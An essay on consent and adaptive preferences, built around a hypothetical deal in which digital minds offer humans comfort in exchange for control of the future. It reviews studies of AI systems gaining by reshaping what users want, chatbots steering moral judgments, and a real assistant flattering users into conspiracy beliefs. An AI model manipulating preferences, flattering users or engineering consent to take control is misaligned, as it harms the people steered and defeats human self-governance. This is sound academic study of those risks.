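# Consent and adaptive preferences when digital minds can shape what humans want

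## What does consent require, and why does it matter who shapes the preferences behind it?

By consenting, a person permits others to do something that would otherwise wrong that person. Medicine, sexual ethics, contract law and political philosophy all rely on consent, and philosophers in each field ask what makes it valid and why it matters. These questions become unfamiliar if the party asking for consent is a far more capable mind that can also change what people want. Such a mind might one day make humans an offer, and whether they could validly accept or refuse it depends on what consent is for.

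In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2026) describes an everyday case of consent and a medical one. A guest admires an ornament on a host's bookshelf, and the host offers it as a gift. The guest does nothing wrong by taking it home, though taking it without the offer would be theft. In the medical case, a patient has an illness that will leave them incapacitated and often too exhausted to work. An experimental operation might cure or kill them. The patient books it, turns up on the day and signs the form. The surgeon may then operate, which would have been wrong without the patient's consent.

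In both cases a few words or a signature change what somebody else may do. Philosophers call this ability a normative power. Promising is another normative power, but it creates a duty instead of lifting one. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) traces the power of consent to the value of autonomy. If a woman's consent made no difference to what others may do with her body or her belongings, she would have little say in how her life goes. The permission that consent gives is also narrow. In an example from *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum 2018), someone who asks a friend to pierce her ears permits only the piercing, on the unstated condition that the needle is sterile.

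### What makes consent valid

*The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) reports wide agreement on five conditions for valid consent: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and a token of consent. The token is the outward sign, such as a signature or a nod, and the other four determine whether it counts as valid consent.

Competence is the capacity to make a particular decision. Doctors in the United States commonly test whether a patient can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what the options would mean for them, and reason about those options. Bromwich and Millum think this test is too strict for some decisions. They imagine Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years and wants to do so again. He fails the test because he cannot keep the difference between giving blood and giving plasma in mind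 long enough to compare them, yet it seems odd that someone else should have to decide for him. But it seems right to keep him from deciding alone whether to join a risky drug trial that he believes will cure his leukaemia. Bromwich and Millum therefore split competence into two rights. Anyone who can value things has the power to give consent, but only someone who can bear responsibility for their decisions has a claim that others not overrule them for their own good.

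A person asking for consent must disclose relevant information, and deception can make the consent invalid. If a surgeon lies about the risks of an operation, the patient's signature does not authorize it. Philosophers disagree about why. Tom Dougherty holds that people waive only the rights they intend to waive, so they have not consented to an act if a fact hidden from them would have changed their answer. Bromwich and Millum reply with a case that Dougherty himself raises. Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused had she known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney's consent is invalid but excuses Candace because she could not reasonably have known. Bromwich and Millum find this implausible, since consent would then fail whenever an unknown fact would have changed the person's answer. On their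 account, a lie invalidates consent because it lets the liar control the decision, and Candace did not control Courtney's decision.

Consent requires understanding, but ignorance does not always invalidate it, and the source of the ignorance matters. If nobody has yet discovered a drug's side effects, a volunteer who has been told everything researchers know can still consent to take it. Cases are harder when the facts are available but the person does not take them in. Many volunteers in medical trials overestimate the benefits to themselves and play down the risks, even after a plain explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, some philosophers regard their consent as defective because they have not really authorized what happens to them. Others accept it because the researchers gave them a fair chance to understand. A third group accepts it if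 the volunteers know that they understand poorly and go ahead anyway. This third view would matter a great deal for agreements between parties of very unequal intelligence, because the weaker party could hardly hope to do more than recognize the limits of its understanding.

Coercion undermines consent by making it involuntary. In the standard case, from Enoch's *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2024), a man agrees to pay because another man has credibly threatened to beat him up. The threat can also come from someone other than the person who receives the consent. In Pettigrew's medical case, a surgeon who knows that the patient's family threatened to cut the patient off does wrong by operating. Writers on medical ethics also worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it distorts the judgment of the person who accepts it.

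### Sovereignty and non-alienation

The usual defence of these conditions appeals to autonomy. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that the word covers two values. A person has autonomy as sovereignty over a matter if they have the last word on it, and autonomy as non-alienation to the extent that their own deep commitments settle it. The two usually go together, so the difference is easy to miss.

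Someone can violate a person's sovereignty without alienating him from his deep commitments. Enoch's example is his daughter, who sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. He appreciates the concern, but sometimes he insists that he knows the risks, that it is his body and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his sovereignty, but she does not alienate him from anything, since none of his deep commitments concerns salt. Enoch has more trouble finding a clear case of alienation without a violation of sovereignty. The closest he offers is a woman with a deep commitment to sexual modesty who, in a moment of weakness, initiates sex. The decision was hers, but it went against what she cares about most deeply.

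Medical refusals show what each value adds. Enoch compares two conscious patients who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, one because she is a committed Christian Scientist, the other because he is terrified of needles. Anyone who transfuses either of them by force overrides a decision that was theirs to make. But the man may well see his fear as a nuisance and wish he were rid of it. The woman endorses her refusal and sees it as part of who she is, so forcing the transfusion on her is also an attack on her self. Enoch draws here on Harry Frankfurt's idea of higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. On this view, a commitment is deep when a person wants to have it and to act on it.

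Sovereignty helps explain why doctors must respect some refusals that are not autonomous in any demanding sense. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple factual mistake, and there is no time to correct him. Medical practice still forbids doctors to operate on him by force. If the decision lies within his sovereignty, it remains his despite the mistake. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if autonomy simply means having the final say within some domain, it cannot also determine where that domain ends. A patient who demands the next available organ ahead of others on the waiting list has no right to it, however autonomous the demand.

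### Digital minds and the settlement

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and may have interests of its own. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what would follow if such minds had stronger claims to resources than humans do. Their central concept is the super-beneficiary, a being that gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human can. The idea builds on Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism would require sacrificing everyone to it.

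Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, several of them mundane. Software can be copied quickly and cheaply. A digital mind needs no housing, food or clean air, and the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might, in their illustration, sustain ten digital minds for a year. Faster hardware could let a digital mind have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Other routes are more speculative, such as pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce. Some of the nine matter only on particular theories of well-being, but their variety makes it more likely that at least one would work.

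If such beings existed, simple utilitarianism would tell humans to hand over everything. Shulman and Bostrom look for something both sides could live with, and they compare three policies:

| Policy | Share to humans | Share to super-beneficiaries | How it fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Best from an ordinary human point of view |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best from a total utilitarian point of view |
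| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B for the utilitarian; perhaps 90% or more as good as A for humans |

The second estimate for policy C makes more sense given the sums involved. Shulman and Bostrom expect an economy of digital minds to be many orders of magnitude richer than today's, so a ten-thousandth of it would still make every human vastly wealthier than people are now and provide most of what they could want from wealth. They offer the 90% figure tentatively, and it depends on what humans care about. Someone who wants a comfortable life loses almost nothing under C, but someone who wants humanity to decide the long-run future loses nearly everything.

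Policy C is a division of resources, and Shulman and Bostrom do not propose it as an offer with a condition. This reference adds the condition as an illustration. Suppose that digital minds offer every human a very good life, and humans together 0.01% of all resources, if humans give up any say over the rest. Call this the settlement. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, see a plausible case for certain minimum levels, including a fantastically good life for everybody and at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources per person. The settlement does well on these two, and eight billion people who split 0.01% equally would each get about twelve times that minimum share. It does badly on another minimum. They suggest, with less confidence, that present-day humanity should control something like 10% of the total, a thousand times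 what the settlement leaves it.

One could argue that the digital minds don't need anyone's consent, as with the organ waiting list, because humans never had a right to most of the universe. This argument is strongest for distant galaxies that nobody has reached, and much weaker for the things humans already own and govern, which the settlement also covers. Even if humans have a weak claim to the resources, they could still have a claim to a say in how the world goes.

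### When the offering party can change the answer

Surgeons have a duty of disclosure partly because they know more than their patients. In the settlement the gap in knowledge is wider, and the digital minds can both foresee how people will answer and change the wants that produce the answer. Foresight alone does not undermine a choice. A host who knows that an old friend will accept a second coffee does not make her accept it. But a party that can foresee the response to every wording, date and messenger can pick the combination that gets a yes. And a party with years to work could use conversation, entertainment, schooling or the arrangement of daily life to change what people hope for, until most of them want just what the settlement gives.

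The humans who sign the settlement are competent adults. The digital minds disclose the terms truthfully, and the humans understand them. Nobody makes a threat, and everyone signs. The settlement seems to meet all five conditions of valid consent because none of them explicitly concerns where the signers' wants came from.

Pettigrew's two cases suggest that this gap is real if we change their histories. Suppose the host offers the ornament because a bullying family punished every wish the host had for themselves, until only self-denying wishes remained. Suppose the patient chooses the dangerous operation because a whole society taught that a life without work is worthless. Both act on preferences that are really theirs and whose content is unobjectionable, yet it seems at least somewhat wrong to take the ornament or to operate. The best-known preferences of this type are adaptive preferences,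 which people have because the alternatives are, or seemed, out of reach. For Pettigrew, the problem is that the pressure left people little room, and few alternative ways of thinking, for making up their own minds. But his cases all involve unjust pressure, and he sets aside whether pressure from a just source could have the same effect. This leaves open the case of a digital mind that shapes human wants gently and with good intentions.

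Bromwich and Millum's account of lying suggests how the existing conditions for consent might cover cases where someone's wants have been replaced. If deception invalidates consent because it controls the decision, then replacing someone's wants should invalidate it too, since that controls the decision at least as firmly. But it is hard to say which influences count as control. Parents, friends, books and good arguments all change what people want, and nobody thinks that a person who was argued into an operation has failed to consent to it. A rule that excluded every influence would make all consent invalid.

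Enoch's two values do not resolve the matter either. People whose wants had changed would still have the last word on the settlement. They might also endorse their new wants wholeheartedly, as the Christian Scientist endorses hers, so signing would fit their deepest commitments. If something is still wrong, it must be how they acquired those commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) includes the origin of motives in its general definition of autonomy, which requires motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or distorting outside forces.

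Shulman and Bostrom consider the reverse case, in which humans shape the preferences of digital minds. Their compromise would be more stable if the new digital minds favoured it, so they ask whether humans may engineer the preferences of minds they create "so as to ensure their consent". They compare this with editing a child's genes to instil particular dispositions, which many people would find troubling even if it were safe. They give two reasons why digital minds may be different. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. An engineered mind could also be unified, without buried inclinations that the added preference would thwart.

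Neither reason applies to living humans. They have a default, the preferences they already hold, which a digital mind could leave as they are. They also have many older attachments that a new want could conflict with. So if engineered consent is doubtful for digital minds, it should be more doubtful for people.

Bostrom and Shulman propose, very tentatively, that informed consent is "not reliably sufficient to safeguard the interests of AIs", even of AIs as capable as a human adult, particularly where someone has engineered the consent. They also advise against making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to have been made, since a designer could build in that gladness. They do not explicitly draw the same conclusion about consent for humans, but they think powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade, and they warn of changes in motivation that remove the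 wish to reverse them. Their suggested safeguards include stronger standards for informed consent, limits on human exposure to extreme persuasion, and guardian AIs that stand between people and the persuaders.

Stronger standards would have to cover cases where one party has the power to shape the other's wants and may or may not have used it. Medical ethics has a milder version of this problem. A patient whose own doctor invites her to join the doctor's study may fear worse care if she declines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many regard her consent as involuntary even if the doctor did nothing to cause the fear, because the imbalance of power makes the fear reasonable. The patient at least knows that she is afraid, whereas someone who has come to want the settlement may not notice anything wrong. If the digital minds assure her that they left her wants alone, she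 has only their word for it.

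## Why would AI systems change what people want, and how far do they do so already?

A digital mind could have a reason to change what people want even if it wished them well. If its task is to satisfy people, it can give them what they want or lead them to want something easier to provide, and the second sometimes takes less effort. Developers of today's AI systems face a smaller version of this problem. They train many systems to earn high scores from users or paid raters, and a system can raise its scores by changing what those people want.

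### How a system built to please can gain by changing people

Most methods for aligning AI systems with human wishes treat those wishes as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step, where each action earns a reward and leads to a new state of the world. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts, M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩:

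- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ (theta) is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A single cognitive state, θ, covers everything that affects how the person judges things, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- T is the transition function. It gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action.
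- Rθ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. It gives the score that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to an action and its result.

The ordinary process has a single reward function that no action can change. Here the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another, which may change the score the same event gets. The definition doesn't specify which cognitive state's scores count. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best when scored from every cognitive state the person could reach.

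The researchers' main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores these actions very differently in his natural state than he does as a conspiracy theorist. The scores for doing nothing come from an appendix example that the researchers describe as mathematically identical to this one.

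| | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the designers tell the system to maximize the sum of the scores that Bob gives at each of H steps. The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob still dislikes what he sees, and each later one scores +100, because by then he likes it. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, while doing nothing earns 10H. Influence therefore earns less than doing nothing over two steps (0 against 20), but more over three (100 against 30) and ten (800 against 100). A system that looks at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although nobody asked it to and Bob objected at the start.

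Influence raises the system's total score here because the loss happens once and the gain recurs. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and a change that the person cannot undo. If the person's average score per step after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that looks far enough ahead does best by making the change. For a digital mind that expected to deal with people for decades, the later gains could therefore outweigh almost any initial resistance.

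One might object that the scores were chosen to produce this result. If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first score should be far below −100, and it should fall further the longer he would stay one. Carroll and colleagues reply that Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores until the objective favors influence again, and the adjustments would never end. A defender of the objective could also accept the result and say that Bob is better off as a contented conspiracy theorist. But this assumes that the scores of his two selves are on one scale and that their sum measures how well his life goes, and philosophers dispute both assumptions.

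### Eight ways of deciding whose preferences count

One fix is to score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start, so that the system gains nothing by making him easier to please. This works if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to show him that content forever. If his preferences happen to change, the system will change them back, against his wishes at the time. Asking him again every year may not help, since the system will have kept him wanting more. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

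Scoring an AI system by a person's initial preferences can even push the person away from those preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition urges him to write. He becomes a poet and hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him every day because it is still scored by his earlier preferences.

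Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each moment | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob at the end, looking back | Makes him a conspiracy theorist, even with only one step | Ignores all his earlier selves |
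| Initial reward | Bob at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Locks in the starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each moment, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
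| Myopic reward | Bob now, one step ahead | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers pick | Depends on their pick | Designers must decide which self is right |
| ParetoUD | Every self that Bob could become | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

All eight either reward influence that people might not want or forbid so much that the system is of little use. ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if every self the person could become would find it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be made better for any self without making it worse for another. Under this rule, any reachable self who would rather keep a say over the future than have a very good life could veto the settlement,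 however glad the other selves would be to sign. The addict who does not want treatment could also veto treatment.

Carroll and colleagues use a second example to argue that no formula of this type can be right in every case. Diana is scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she scores it at +100 and is glad that the trainer bothered her. These scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Because the scores match, justifying the difference requires a theory of which changes in a person are legitimate.

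Limiting how far ahead a system looks does not solve the problem either. It would protect Bob, because influencing him brings no net reward within one or two steps. But clickbait is rewarded immediately, and users lose trust in the recommendations later, so a system that looks only a few steps ahead will choose it. This is partly why YouTube explored systems that look further ahead.

Existing systems are trained in ways that resemble some of the riskier objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since raters judge an answer after it has had its effect on them. This gives the chatbot an incentive to flatter them, sound authoritative or hide information. Carroll and colleagues stress that these comparisons depend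 on simplifying assumptions, and a real training process may not exactly match any of the eight objectives.

### A budget for influence

Another approach is to permit influence but limit it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should do this because any system people use regularly will shape what they want. Their bounded-influence constraint compares the course a person's preferences are expected to take under the AI system's policy, π, with the course expected under a baseline policy, π₀. The distance between the two at time t is Δ(t). The system must keep the sum of these distances over the whole period within a budget, B, and each distance within a cap, δmax.

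Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much a woman cares about having a say over humanity's future, and she would stay at 8 under the baseline. If a digital mind moves her to 7.5 and she stays there for ten years, the yearly gaps of 0.5 add up to 5 points of the budget. A lasting change therefore uses more of the budget than a passing one of the same size, which seems right.

The formula has two gaps. The cap limits how far her preferences can move from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. With a cap of 0.5, the digital mind could move her the whole half point on the first day. The constraint also compares expected preferences, which are averages, so a policy with an even chance of moving her two points up or two points down would count as no influence. A designer could fix both gaps by capping the change from one step to the next and by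 comparing the full range of outcomes.

It is harder to say who sets the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave open both the baseline and the size of the budget. They suggest a baseline of minimal intervention in some settings, and perhaps the influence of a human tutor in education. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention fails where people's preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, because a system might then have to intervene to preserve people's agency. If the digital minds choose the baseline, they could choose the preferences people would form after a lifetime among friendly digital minds, and years of gentle steering towards the settlement would then count as zero influence. Even if humans insisted on choosing the baseline, they would still need a prediction of what they would have wanted otherwise, and the digital minds might be the only ones able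 to make it.

### Can a conversation change someone's values?

Many experiments show that AI systems can change opinions about facts and policies, but fewer test whether they can change values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 people, mostly students in their early twenties, at the University of Hong Kong, and excluded one for incomplete data. The other 53 read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, then talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to move the rating without admitting it. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. In the other four rounds, a neutral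 chatbot talked about things like cats and dogs. Participants rated each scenario again right after the chat, and 47 of them rated the scenarios once more about two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | People | Mean rating before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatted about neutral topics | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

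Five minutes moved the average rating by half a point towards leniency and by a point and a quarter towards strictness, and the ratings had not returned to their old level two weeks later. Teng and colleagues report that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. They contrast the effect's persistence with earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days.

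The design makes it hard to tell persuasion from chance. Someone whose settled view is a 6 may give an 8 one day, and will then probably give a lower number the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, so this effect would move them in the same direction. The stable average in the neutral rounds does not rule this out, because it combines high first ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise. The researchers' overall index of persuasion has a similar flaw. In the persuasion rounds it counts any move in the chatbot's direction as positive, but in the neutral rounds it counts only rises as positive.

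Teng and colleagues address this by splitting the neutral rounds according to whether the first rating was above or below 5. Right after the chat, ratings had moved in the persuasion rounds but not in the matching neutral ones, for both leniency and strictness. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, but their evidence that it lasted is weaker. To check whether it lasted, they compared the third rating with the second, not the first. Ratings of neutral scenarios that people had first rated above 5 fell significantly over the two weeks, as regression to the mean predicts, so some of the drop in the leniency rounds might have happened without any persuasion. For strictness, the difference between persuasion and neutral rounds over the same interval was not significant.

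The experiment has other limits. Nobody discussed the scenario in the neutral rounds, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's steering from the effect of thinking about the case for five minutes. The researchers chose scenarios that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, which left room for movement both ways. Views on whether a teammate should pass the ball to people other than his friends may move more easily than views on issues such as torture. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed little and inconsistently.

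Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. This would matter for consent, since people can hardly resist or correct for steering that they don't notice. But the researchers inferred this lack of awareness from participants' ratings of how likeable and how convincing each chatbot was, which did not differ significantly between the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one. They did not ask participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds, and people could notice such an attempt and still rate the persuasive chatbot as highly as the neutral one.

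A larger, later experiment points to a weaker effect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a preregistered study (one whose plan is fixed in advance) of 200 adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a dilemma from someone seeking advice, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice, while the rest read a fixed AI reply to it. The researchers introduced the chatbots as thinking partners. Conversation shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily.

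Differences between the two experiments may explain the gap. The Hong Kong chatbot had instructions to push people on one judgment at a time, while the thinking partners had no such target and the questionnaire measured broad priorities. The larger study also compared two groups that both received AI advice, so it isolates the effect of conversing but would miss any change that reading the AI's reply caused in both groups. Together, the experiments suggest that a short conversation can shift how people weigh a particular case, and that their general priorities recover quickly when nobody is trying to change them.

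### What happens in ordinary use

Experiments show what a chatbot can do when researchers set it up to influence people. To study everyday use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgments not authentically their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above it, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

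The researchers distinguish the potential for such disempowerment from disempowerment that actually occurs. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions has the potential to disempower the patient, whether or not she misuses that control. A user who keeps asking Claude whether he is a good person gives it a chance to replace his judgment, but he may still form his own view. Transcripts show this potential fairly well but rarely show what happened afterward. The researchers counted a case as actual disempowerment only when they saw signs such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

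Severe potential was rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. It usually arose through flattery, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief that agencies were stalking him. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

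Actual distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations in the sample (roughly 720) and actual distortion of actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some users ended relationships or filed documents based on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of value judgments in this sample.

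That zero is weak evidence about whether people's values changed, which matters most for consent. The method could detect such a distortion only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation. A person whose values had changed would have no regret to express, as Bob has none once he enjoys the conspiracy theories. The classifier, another version of Claude, was also imprecise. It came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The researchers think their figures for actual distortion are probably lower bounds.

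People seem to like conversations that could disempower them. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when the signs concerned value judgments or actions, probably because those signs often included regret. Users choose whether to leave a rating, so the sample may be unrepresentative. The ratings also don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

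A company that trained directly on such approval would reward some of the influence that people fail to notice. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which score candidate answers during training, would do the same. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and had the model choose the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average answer. The model had been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the effect of user approval without reversing it.

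In many of the flagged conversations, users asked for the influence. They asked Claude who was right in a quarrel, whether a partner was abusive or what to write in a break-up message, and they seldom pushed back. An adult is free to defer to an adviser, and Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself. But a user who repeatedly defers may have fewer convictions of their own to draw on when making a larger decision.

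The protests over GPT-4o show how a product can help create a desire that then becomes an argument for keeping the product. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had come to see the model as a friend or partner and others because they preferred the way it wrote. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Users protested again when the company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Their attachment could be real even though a product had caused it, just as people grow attached to friends by spending time with them. But asking users only whether they wanted the model would not show whether they were better off for wanting it.

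### From chatbots to far more capable minds

Carroll and colleagues' argument applies to a system that tries to satisfy people. The digital minds in the settlement would have a simpler motive to change what people want, because they would get 99.99% of all resources and sole control over them if humans agreed. But they might care enough about honesty or human autonomy not to use their power to shape human wants. A model of incentives cannot settle whether they would use it, since it takes the system's goal as given.

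The small effects found with current systems do not prove that AI influence has a low limit, or that a more capable mind could make people want anything it liked. The Hong Kong chatbot had five minutes per scenario and ran on a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. None of the studies followed people through years of daily contact, or tested whether AI could change a commitment as deep as the wish that humans should govern themselves. Such commitments may resist any argument, or they may give way slowly to schooling, entertainment and companionship that never argue against them, and five-minute conversations cannot show which is true.

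More capable AI systems could also change people in ways that are harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues had to rely on what users said during the conversation, and a digital mind that left people content would prompt few complaints. Teng and colleagues could detect a change because they had asked people for their views before the chatbot spoke to them. The equivalent for the settlement would be a record of what people wanted before the digital minds began to influence them, kept by someone the digital minds could not influence.

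## What is wrong with a preference that has adapted to circumstances?

Suppose someone did keep such a record, and a century after the signing it shows a change in what people want. The people who accepted the settlement wanted a say over the future and gave it up with regret. Their great-grandchildren have very good lives and don't want that say. They like the settlement and find the idea of governing the universe tedious. One could conclude that the settlement has turned out well, since the people who live under it want what they have, or that their contentment counts for little because the settlement produced it. Philosophers have argued about a simpler version of this dispute since the early 1980s.

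### The fox and the grapes

In a fable retold by La Fontaine, a starving fox cannot reach ripe grapes high on a trellis, so he declares them too green. The social theorist Jon Elster took the fable as his starting point in *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983). Utilitarians want society to satisfy people's wants as fully as possible. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he will never eat them, so his opinion cannot justify keeping them from him. Elster calls this kind of change in what someone wants adaptive preference formation. He had already raised the problem in a 1982 essay, also called "Sour Grapes", as an objection to every variety of utilitarianism.

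The same objection applies to the settlement. If people stopped wanting a say because they had lost it, the digital minds cannot justify taking it away by pointing out that people are now content.

The objection applies to fewer people than it seems to, because not everyone who settles for less has adapted. Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that a preference is adaptive when it is explained by a belief that some option is unavailable, rather than by the merits of the available options. Enoch adds that whether a preference is adaptive depends on which options it compares. He imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. When she learns that she lacks the talent to compose, she chooses philosophy. Her preference has not adapted, because she always preferred philosophy to law. It becomes adaptive only if she persuades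 herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could compose great music. Similarly, a fox has not adapted if it leaves the grapes for duller food while still believing they are sweet, or if it decides that the climb is too risky.

Great-grandchildren who only prefer the settlement to poverty therefore do not have adaptive preferences, and neither do those who would like a say but find governing too much work. The definition fits those who would turn down a say even if it required no sacrifice, and who do not want one because it is out of reach.

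### Planning, learning and manipulation

People also change their wants on purpose. A Stoic who cannot become rich may train himself to care less about money. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it can support autonomy, whereas adaptation happens without the person's awareness. He expects that adaptation tends to make people give up more than their circumstances require, while a planner can fit his wants exactly to what is possible. Adaptation also usually makes people think less of what they cannot have, while planning makes them think more of what they can.

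On this evidence, great-grandchildren who find their lives absorbing should worry us less than great-grandchildren who sneer at the idea that humans once governed themselves. But Mongin (1991), in a critical study of Elster's work, points out that ordinary utility theory cannot distinguish marking down the grapes from marking up everything else, because its scale has no absolute zero. To tell them apart, an observer would have to rely on other evidence, such as how people talk about the option they lack.

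Learning can also change a preference, and Elster distinguishes it from adaptation by asking whether the change would reverse. If someone lowers the trellis and the fox wants the grapes again, his indifference depended on their height, not their taste. Someone who has tried both options and learned which she likes should keep her preference when the available options change.

A preference that survives this test may still not rest on learning, because habits last too. Mongin describes a farmer who once worked in the city and returns nostalgically to the countryside. He may know from experience that country life suits him, or he may be addicted to it. Great-grandchildren who refused to take back a say in governing could not have learned from experience that it is unpleasant, since none of them has ever done it. Also, nobody could run the test unless the digital minds were willing, because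 only they could hand back a say. Asking people how they would answer such an offer is a poor substitute, because it relies on the preferences under suspicion.

With this test, we can also mistake an effect of living conditions for an effect of a closed option. Mongin illustrates this with one of Elster's own examples, a man who wants to be in Paris whenever he is in London and in London whenever he is in Paris. He can always travel, so his options stay the same and only the state he is in changes. Perhaps the great-grandchildren would care just as little about governing if they could have a say tomorrow, because a century of comfort has turned their attention elsewhere. Finding out would require comparing them with people who have the same comforts and still have a say.

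Elster offers two more formal signs of autonomy, and Mongin shows that they can conflict. One is that a person most wants something she cannot have, which suggests that her wants have not simply followed her options. The other, which Elster proposes only tentatively, is that no change in her options reverses a strict preference. In Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution, people at first preferred the old way of life to an industrial one. Later they preferred industrial life, but most of all they wanted a fairer industrial society that was not available. Elster sees this as a step towards autonomy, but people had reversed a strict preference, which violates the second criterion. Mongin also finds it puzzling that villagers in the example have opinions about an industrial society before one existed.

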